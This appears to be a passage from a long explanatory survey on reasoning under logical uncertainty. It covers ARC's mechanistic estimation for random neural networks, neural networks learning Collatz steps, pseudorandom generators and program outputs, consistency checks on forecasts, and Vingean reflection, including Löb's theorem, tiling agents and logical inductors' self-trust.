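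The center's "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that an estimator given the right explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network M, there should be an explanation no longer than a constant times the length of M's parameters. Given this explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of M, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of M's output. Since an explanation could contain the answer, in the full version the estimator must answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and its error is averaged over questions.

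The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the center doesn't define formally. In an example from its researchers, a simple argument suggests that a network with n input bits has an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs somebody checks. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument for expecting 1 on the other inputs.

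Sampling's accuracy is easy to match for rare events. With k runs, sampling has a mean squared error of about p/k for an event of probability p. Always answering 0 has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever k is less than 1/p. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about guessing the combination of a lock. So an estimator could meet the center's condition on error and still give no useful information about an event with probability 10<sup>−18</sup>. The researchers hope that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

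### Averages without running the network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for one simple type of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes a list of numbers through several layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. They chose the weights at random, then estimated a particular network's average output over inputs from the standard normal distribution.

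The average is easy to calculate for a single unit in the first layer. If its weights are 3 and 4, its weighted sum is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its average after ReLU is that standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers, the sums are only approximately normal and the units are correlated, so Wu and colleagues carry cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer. With K = 2, they track means and covariances. With larger values of K, they also correct for departures from the normal distribution.

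In a layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, so approximating it matters less in wider networks. A unit's variance doesn't shrink this way, so Wu and colleagues calculate such terms more exactly. They also add a correction for odd K. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

They tested networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 4 to 256 units per layer. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. The results below compare their faster versions with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations. These results are for networks with 256 units per layer, averaged over five sets of random weights.

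| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

A 1,000-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error was about 30 times smaller. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which uses more evenly spread samples, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

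Wu and colleagues also prove that their method is faster than sampling in wide enough networks, provided that the number of layers is fixed, polynomials replace ReLU, and the target squared error ε² is at most of order 1/n². To reach a squared error of order ε², sampling needs time of order n²/ε², because it does about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² multiplications. Under these conditions, their method needs only order n/ε².

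They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a check of whether a value exceeds 3. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing 0 for any probability below about one in 5,700. Their method's relative error was under 30% even at a probability of one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. This result is the most encouraging for the center's purpose because the method's advantage grew as the event became rarer.

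### Will it work for trained networks?

The computation required grows quickly with depth and accuracy. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the squared error is at most of order (L/n)ᴷ, so a deeper network has to be wider as well. Each increase in K multiplies the computation by about n. They don't know whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when high accuracy is needed. A comment on *ARC progress update* adds that many of the series involved never converge, which becomes a problem at high accuracy. Counting arithmetic operations also makes the method look faster than it currently is, since minor operations that contribute little to the count take up most of its running time.

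A more basic objection is that random weights are the easiest case for a presumption of independence. Each weight is independent of the others, so unexplained correlations stay small. Training adjusts the weights together to produce particular behaviour, and the resulting correlations are what one wants to know about. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

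Wu and colleagues mention that Kirsten Fischer and colleagues used a similar method in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But that work concentrated on means and covariances, and the guarantees for random networks don't carry over to trained networks. To handle trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, selected by training, and a random remainder. They expect that finding the structure will require a record of the training process.

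The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would cover training, has not been done. The center's researchers think an algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the compute would be a small sacrifice for reliable estimates of catastrophic behaviour, but the existence of such an algorithm is only a conjecture so far. The estimator would also need a formal description of the inputs, which is available for board games but not for everything people might type into a chatbot.

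*Returning to ARC*, a post by the center's executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". Wu and colleagues illustrate that ambition with chess. If the general conjecture is right, someone with a record of how two chess programs were trained could estimate how often one would beat the other by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, using no more computation than having them play.

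## Do neural networks learn to predict computations?

"Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, left open whether a practical learning system would pick up logical patterns. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the results of several kinds of computation. The networks often find patterns that hold for new inputs, but they seldom learn a method that works for every input.

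A network that predicts a computation correctly might be doing one of three things. It might return memorised answers for inputs close to its training data. It might use a shortcut, such as relying on the fact that the squaring machine repeats itself every four steps. Or it might carry out the computation internally, going through the same intermediate states as the program.

Memorised cases don't help with inputs unlike the training data. A shortcut works wherever its pattern holds, however long the computation runs. Running the computation internally works on any input, but only for as many steps as the network has room for. Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence for each piece of output.

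### Part of a Collatz trajectory

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on the Collatz rule. They combine each tripling with the halving that must follow it, so an odd number n becomes (3n + 1)/2. The task is to repeat this k times until the number is even, then halve it j times until it is odd again. From 27 the path is 27, 41, 62, 31, so k = 2, j = 1 and the answer is 31. In general the answer is

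((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ʲ

so anyone who knows k and j can skip the steps in between. The last k + j + 1 binary digits of n determine both, a relation that the experiments suggested and that Charton and Narayanan then proved.

They trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10<sup>12</sup> each, with their answers, and tested them on 100,000 others. There are half a trillion possible inputs, so almost none of the test numbers had appeared in training. Accuracy depended heavily on the base.

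| Base | Accuracy | Pairs (k, j) that the network predicts well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | (1, 1) |
| 11 | 37% | Also (2, 1) |
| 5 | 55% | Also (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 21 | 71% | Also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |
| 24 | 99.7% | Nearly all pairs with k up to 8, and some beyond |

During training, accuracy jumps each time a network learns a new pair (k, j), and the pairs come in the same order in every base. A network is nearly perfect on the pairs it has learned and almost always wrong on the others. In over 90% of failures, the networks do the right arithmetic for the wrong k or j. For example, the path from 13 is 13, 20, 10, 5, so k = 1 and j = 2. The base-11 network hasn't learned that pair, and its usual error on such numbers is to halve one time too few, which would give 10.

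These results rule out memorised answers and suggest that the network uses a shortcut, applying the formula for a limited list of pairs. When k is too large for a network, it usually answers as if it had stopped tripling early and then halved once, although the number at that point is still odd. A network that followed the rule step by step wouldn't do that, although running only a limited number of steps could also explain why a network halves too few times. Charton and Narayanan studied only inputs and outputs, so what happens inside the networks remains uncertain.

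Despite the 99.7%, the base-32 network, one of the best, was wrong on every test number ending in ten or more 1s in binary, which are the numbers one less than a multiple of 1,024. Only one odd number in 512 is like this, so these errors barely affect accuracy on a random test. Training on more numbers with large k raised the base-24 network to 100%, but almost all the odd-base networks then fell to about zero.

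Each prediction also covers only about four steps on average, since k and j both average 2. A number near 10<sup>12</sup> typically needs about 190 steps to reach 1, or roughly 48 consecutive predictions. At 99.7% accuracy per prediction, all 48 would be right about 87% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because the last predictions involve small numbers, and only about 300 of the 300 million training examples were below a million.

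Experiments on cellular automata also show that a network can fail to learn a simple rule. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), a two-layer transformer scored 28.7% on automaton worlds from its training data and 25.8% on new ones. Both scores rose to 99.9% when the design gave it each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the latest frame. The first network had not learned that only nearby cells matter. Memorising the training worlds doesn't explain its low scores, because it did about as badly on those worlds as on new ones. However, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a transformer can recover entries of an automaton's rule table that were missing from its training data, though it accepts earlier findings that transformers fail on sequences longer than those they trained on.

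### Pseudorandom number generators

A pseudorandom number generator is a program whose outputs look random. One simple type, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the last number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after dividing by m, the modulus:

xₜ₊₁ = (axₜ + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, after which it repeats. It looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate. In binary, the last digit repeats every 2 steps, the last two digits every 4 and the last three every 8.

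Tao Tao, Darshil Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number from the earlier ones. They tested the networks on values of a and c that were not in the training data. With a fixed modulus, a single layer was enough for m = 2,048, and a two-layer network reached 100% accuracy at m = 2<sup>32</sup>, given enough of the sequence. Deeper networks could also predict sequences with new moduli, up to about 2<sup>16</sup>.

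Early in training, the networks could predict only sequences with cycles short enough to repeat within the input, which requires only copying. They later learned to predict longer cycles and, at the same time, became able to handle new parameters.

Tao and colleagues also looked inside the networks. To predict the next number, the one-layer network looks back by the largest power of two it can, say 128 places. The last seven binary digits repeat every 128 steps, so the network copies them from that earlier number and uses other earlier numbers to predict the higher digits. When the researchers blocked everything except the look back, the network still got the copied digits right but no longer predicted the higher ones correctly.

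This is good evidence of a shortcut, because a network that worked out the rule and then ran it would need far less of the sequence. In the example, someone who knows that m is 16 can determine a and c from three consecutive numbers, 1, 8 and 11. The same is true of all the test sequences whose modulus is a power of two. The networks instead needed a number of terms that grew roughly as the fourth root of m. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can be constructed to run such a generator, but training didn't produce one here.

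In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, which shift, mix and drop binary digits before each output. For moduli m from 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>22</sup>, the networks needed to see about ½√m outputs to predict the next one with 90% accuracy, or 128 outputs for m = 2<sup>16</sup> and 1,024 for m = 2<sup>22</sup>. Training also became harder as the modulus grew. At m = 2<sup>20</sup>, a network trained from scratch had reached only 4% accuracy when its training budget ran out, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Getting past this required training that began with a smaller modulus.

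The default generator in the Python numerical library NumPy is of this type and has m = 2<sup>128</sup>. If the same trend continued, a network would need about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> outputs to predict it. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, given the multiplier and the modulus, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. So a usable pattern exists even at that size, but the networks' way of finding patterns would be impractical. Tao and Barkeshli did not test cryptographically secure generators, which should be much harder to predict.

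### Asking a language model what a program will print

Language models face a more varied version of this problem when they have to predict a program's output from its code and input. CRUXEval, an older test of this ability, uses Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. In each of the 400 cases, the model has to predict the program's output on two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. For the longer run, it also has to predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after the loop ends.

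| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

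Reasoning lets a model write out intermediate work before it answers. The large gap between the settings suggests that the models succeed mostly by working through the calculation in writing, and that they are much worse at predicting a result without doing so.

The models made more errors on longer runs. In Python cases with high reasoning, switching to the longer input turned 339 right answers into wrong ones and only 26 wrong answers into right ones. But Chen and colleagues warn that the longer inputs also change which parts of the program run and how large the numbers get, so length may not be the only cause. The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing graphs. The best setting got 6 of 120 questions about it right, and the other six got none right.

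In one of the cases, a model could get the correct answer either by following every step of the program or by spotting a pattern, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did. The program reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a running total after each digit. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the answer is 251,502. The total after r repetitions is always r(r + 1), so a model that spotted this after a few steps could calculate 501 × 502 = 251,502 without following the rest.

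Asking models about intermediate values helps to distinguish the two. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe "superficial execution", in which models give the right output without getting the intermediate states right. They also found that accuracy varied significantly between programs that do the same thing in different ways. Both findings are evidence against faithful execution, at least as a general account. Memorised answers probably don't explain most of the successes in the test by Chen and colleagues, because it uses specially prepared inputs, though the models may well have seen some of the contest programs before.

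Training can make models better at predicting what a program will do. Chen and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9% when Meta added records of Python programs running to the training data. Even so, someone who can run a program should not rely on a model's prediction if the program is unfamiliar and runs for a long time.

Running a program is less helpful when the question is whether it ever stops. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model trained on such records, includes a preliminary test in which two models with reasoning each answered this question correctly for about 94% of programs. The programs came from collections used to test termination-checking software. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) also found that models are often good at predicting termination. But when a program runs forever, they frequently fail to describe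 the endless run in a way that checking software accepts. One would hope that good reasoning under logical uncertainty gives correct answers even without a proof, but a user can then rely only on the model's track record on similar programs.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

A model's probabilities can be checked for coherence before anyone knows the right answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this by calculating how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the model. This trader is a practical counterpart to the traders in logical induction.

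The arbitrage measure treats the model's probabilities as prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The measure is the largest profit a trader can make no matter which events happen.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a candidate winning and 0.6 to that candidate not winning. The trader's best move is to lower the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to 1.

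| Result | Profit on "wins" | Profit on "doesn't win" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins | −10.65 cents | +11.66 cents | About 1 cent |
| Candidate doesn't win | +9.62 cents | −8.61 cents | About 1 cent |

The measure is therefore about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. If the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.01, their sum also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the trader earns nearly six cents because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

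The researchers applied ten checks to models that were current in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the check on an event and its negation in over half of cases. Consistency tracked accuracy to some extent. Across models, the correlation between the total arbitrage measure and forecasting error was 0.62 on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71, while the negation check had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions. Consistency and accuracy are related partly because more capable models are better at both. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, not far below those of the total arbitrage measure.

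Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which uses stock market data, also found incoherence, which was common, often large, and worse when the forecasts had richer logical relations. More coherent models again tended to be more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes the problem to asking for each forecast separately, with nothing to make the answers agree. This resembles the fragmented beliefs that Elga and Rayo describe, where a person never brings two pieces of information together. These tests concern elections and share prices instead of computations, but a model that can't give consistent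 probabilities for an event and its negation is unlikely to do so for a program's possible outputs, which are related in less obvious ways.

Training may make a model's forecasts more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced arbitrage violations. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against an adversary that searches for inconsistencies, using a series of increasingly capable classes of trader. This is similar to the practical experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues suggested. The choice of checks would matter a great deal, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check even though its answers carry no information.

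## What changes when the system predicted is the agent itself or its successor?

When an agent predicts itself, the prediction helps determine what it does next. None of the systems in the earlier sections could react to a prediction. For example, the Collatz path from 27 takes 111 steps, whatever anyone guesses beforehand.

Suppose a machine has a left button, a right button and a screen. If the screen shows a prediction of which button the machine will press, it presses the other one, and if the screen is blank, it presses left. Nobody can show this machine a correct prediction, even with its complete code and unlimited computing power, because showing the prediction makes it false. But someone who kept the screen blank and wrote "left" on a piece of paper would be right every time.

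Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if an agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, a predictor must either be inaccurate or not reveal its prediction to the agent. They compare the problem to mapping an unfinished road when the builders read the map and then build somewhere else. It is also risky for an agent to press whichever of two buttons a screen predicts it will press, because either prediction would be correct and whoever chooses between them would control the agent.

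Probabilities offer a partial way out. Suppose the screen shows a probability p that the machine will press left, and the machine then does so with probability f(p). The figure on the screen is correct if f(p) = p. With f(p) = 1 − p, for example, the correct figure is 1/2. If f is continuous, a correct figure always exists, because the curve starts at or above 0 when p is 0 and ends at or below 1 when p is 1, so it must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere. But if the machine presses left when p is below 1/2 and right otherwise, the curve jumps over the line, and no figure is correct. (Logical induction requires traders to respond continuously to prices for a similar reason.)

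### A model that has to include the modeller

Size is a separate obstacle. Suppose an agent's memory holds n bits and the rest of its world holds at least n+1. The memory has 2ⁿ possible states and the rest of the world has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the memory doesn't have enough states to always record the exact state of the rest of the world, let alone a whole trajectory. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a complete model of the world would have to include a model of the agent that was as big as the agent.

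An agent can know its own design completely, since a program can store and print its own source code. But it can't find out what it will decide by running that code to the end. The copy would start by running another copy, which would start by running another, and none of them would ever finish. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation get stuck in the same way.

### Trusting a successor without knowing its choices

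An agent that rewrites itself or builds a successor needs some confidence in choices the new system will make but the agent can't yet work out. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general must run an entire war and will come up with strategies nobody expected.

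If a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know all of the successor's decisions, and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The parent must therefore reason about the successor in general terms, much as people plan a driving route through a new city without planning each turn of the wheel. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called such reasoning Vingean reflection in a January 2015 MIRI report.

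The earlier bet on whether a digit of pi is even is a small example. A parent that hasn't calculated the digit expects to do better by building a successor that will calculate it and bet only if it is even, although the parent doesn't know whether the successor will bet. The parent does have to assume that the successor will calculate correctly. Standard decision theory can't describe the parent's position because it assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient parent that knew its successor was rational would also know exactly what the successor would do.

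### How Löb's theorem blocks the obvious argument

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. It finds that the most straightforward design can't do this if the agents rely on proofs.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version of the design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that isn't fully trusted. The component can suggest another action only with a proof, in some theory T, that the action is safe, meaning that it has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can conclude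 that this agent will do at least as well as the default.

Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor with the same design and the same theory. The parent would like to approve it by the argument in the last sentence, but it has to carry out that argument inside T:

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves in T that if the successor takes an action b other than the default, then T has a proof that b is safe.
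2. To conclude that b really is safe, it also needs to prove in T that if T has a proof that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this last sentence only if T already proves that b is safe.

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". If T covers enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can identify its axioms, then

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

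Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding "not φ" can't cause a contradiction, and the enlarged theory can prove this too. So it proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. This means "not φ" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

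Let b be a dangerous action, and suppose T proves only truths. Then T has no proof that b is safe, so the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" is true. But T can't prove this statement. The parent can get this kind of assurance only for actions that it could prove safe itself, and it had hoped to leave those proofs to its successor. T also can't include such an assurance as an axiom for every sentence, because it would then prove everything, including 0 = 1.

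If a successor reads only proofs of up to, say, a thousand symbols, its parent could approve it by checking every string up to that length. For each action, the parent would either find a proof that the action is safe or establish that the successor will never find one. But this requires the parent to do all of the successor's possible reasoning in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out if the successor is any smarter than the parent.

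Löb's theorem doesn't prevent people from proving facts about what a program does, as Klein and colleagues did for the operating-system kernel seL4. The obstacle arises when a successor may do anything that it can prove safe, because approving it then means vouching for proofs that nobody has seen. Human programmers can simply believe that T is sound, so they aren't limited in quite the same way. The parent can't use that belief because it acts only on proofs in T.

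### Seven rewrites, and a button that nobody presses

The simplest remedy is to use a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the axiom that everything the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with a later theory only delays this, and each successor can prove less than its parent could.

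Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong if the agents simply trusted each other, using an example they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that waiting is fine, because at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button gets pressed anyway. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment, so nobody ever presses the button.

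An agent that relies on ZFC alone can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what keeps ZFC from running into the paradox. A remedy has to let agents approve good successors without letting them delay forever. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the same trade-off, in which the strongest patches lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

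Some remedies avoid both problems but limit which claims an agent can accept because its successor proves them. One uses an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only truths. Each theory proves that the next is right about any claim that a computer-checkable condition holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". The agent moves to the next theory with each rewrite, and since the numbering goes up instead of down, it never runs out. "The button will be pressed at some time" does not have this form, so the agent can't justify waiting by relying on a successor's proof of it.

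Claims about utility can also take the right form if later times count for less. Suppose each day's utility is between 0 and 1, and the days have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everything after the tenth day can add at most 1/1,024 to the total, so the claim that one plan is at least as good as another breaks down into infinitely many claims about finite periods, each of which a computer can check. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares equally about all future days.

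In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) programmed a version of "if φ is provable, then φ" into HOL4, software for checking proofs in higher-order logic. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite number so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they could extend the method to model polymorphism. Roughly, an agent reasons about an unspecified level of the hierarchy, so it doesn't use up a known number of levels as it rewrites itself.

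*Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems in the area, describes model polymorphism as one of two constructions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It adds that researchers don't consider either construction a final solution, but haven't explained clearly enough what is missing. Agents built this way have an obvious weakness, because they need proofs before they act, while almost everything a real agent believes about the world is uncertain.

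### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked how much an agent could know about its own probabilities without running into a paradox. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if the agent gives φ a probability of 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and within any narrower range around 0.62.

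The principle avoids contradiction on self-referring sentences because its inequalities are strict. Let G be a sentence that means "P(G) is below 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that P(G) is within a billionth of 1/2, but it can't tell whether P(G) is below 1/2. Christiano and his colleagues used a more general version of the argument that the curve must meet the line to prove that some coherent probabilities satisfy the principle for all sentences at once.

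These probabilities are coherent, so no program can compute them. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form as before. Coherence doesn't rule out such delay, because a coherent agent can be certain that somebody will press the button one day and also certain, for each day, that nobody will press it that day. Gaifman's condition would forbid this combination.

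### What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor is a program, so sentences about its own prices are among the sentences that it prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved an introspection theorem that resembles the 2013 principle but applies to probabilities that a computer can calculate. Let a fast program write the sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on. Let a<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub> be probabilities that one can calculate quickly from the market prices, by the kind of continuous rule that traders use, and let δ<sub>n</sub> be a margin that is always positive, easy to calculate and shrinks to 0. Then there are positive errors ε<sub>n</sub>, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

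- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) lies between a<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>("a<sub>n</sub> < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b<sub>n</sub>") > 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>; and
- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) lies outside the range from a<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub> to b<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>("a<sub>n</sub> < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b<sub>n</sub>") < ε<sub>n</sub>.

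The theorem doesn't require anything within the margin around each endpoint, which is where the prices of self-referring sentences end up. If the nth sentence means "my price on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, because traders would buy at a price clearly below that, where the sentence is true, and sell at a price clearly above it, where the sentence is false.

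Vingean reflection also requires beliefs about the future. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's current probability for rain, conditional on her assigning it 80% tomorrow morning, should be 80%. A logical inductor satisfies approximate versions of this idea. For instance, its price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n gets close to the price it expects on a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. If it kept charging 60 cents for sentences whose later price it expected to average 70 cents, a trader could profit by buying early and selling later.

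The self-trust theorem concerns what happens if the later price is high. The later day f(n) can be any day after n, provided that a program can calculate f(n) from n in time polynomial in f(n). The threshold p<sub>n</sub> is a probability that one can calculate from the prices, as before, and δ<sub>n</sub> is again positive and easy to calculate. Let W<sub>n</sub> be 0 if the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) is at most p<sub>n</sub>, and 1 if it is above p<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, and let it rise in a straight line between the two. Then

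E<sub>n</sub>[1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × W<sub>n</sub>] ≳ p<sub>n</sub> × E<sub>n</sub>[W<sub>n</sub>]

where E<sub>n</sub> is the inductor's expectation on day n, 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall tends to 0 as n grows. With p<sub>n</sub> = 0.8, this says roughly that, supposing its later price will be above 80%, the inductor already believes φ<sub>n</sub> to degree 80% or more.

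A sharp threshold would bring back the paradox. For example, the sentence "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be at most 80 cents" is false if the later price is 80.001 cents, so an agent that supposes the later price is above 80 cents should give the sentence a probability of 0, not 80%. The sliding weight makes this case nearly irrelevant. With δ<sub>n</sub> = 0.01, a later price of 80.001 cents gives a W<sub>n</sub> of only 0.001, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

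Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any of this because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs are right. Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove its own consistency, so by non-dogmatism the inductor's probability that PA is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit. But for any computable function f, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols tends to 1, because each of these claims is a theorem and provability induction applies. This may be enough confidence for an agent that only reads proofs of limited length.

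### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

If self-trust held exactly, it would largely justify a successor's choices. Suppose the parent and the successor have the same utility function, and the parent would accept whatever expected utilities the successor calculated for its options if it learned them. The successor will choose the option with the highest expected utility, so the parent must expect that choice to be at least as good as any option it could pick now. This is essentially I. J. Good's argument about free information, applied to the results of the successor's reasoning.

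The theorems about logical inductors don't establish all of this. They concern one sentence at a time and hold only in the limit. If E<sub>n</sub>[W<sub>n</sub>] tends to 0, the self-trust theorem holds whatever the inductor believes about the rare occasions when its later price is high. The theorem also covers only the same inductor's later prices, not those of a successor with a different design. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, and turning it into an agent raises the problem of judging actions it never takes.

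In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results on Vingean reflection so far applied only to limited decision procedures, such as agents that look for any plan that is good enough. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but add that he didn't show such agents would approve similar successors. They sketch basic results showing such approval for several versions of updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

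*Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, says that most existing decision theories fail the test because an agent following one would choose to rewrite itself into something else. Many of the results are still unpublished. It is therefore too early to say that probability has solved the problem, though it has removed the reason for thinking a solution impossible.

### Agents that model one another as equals

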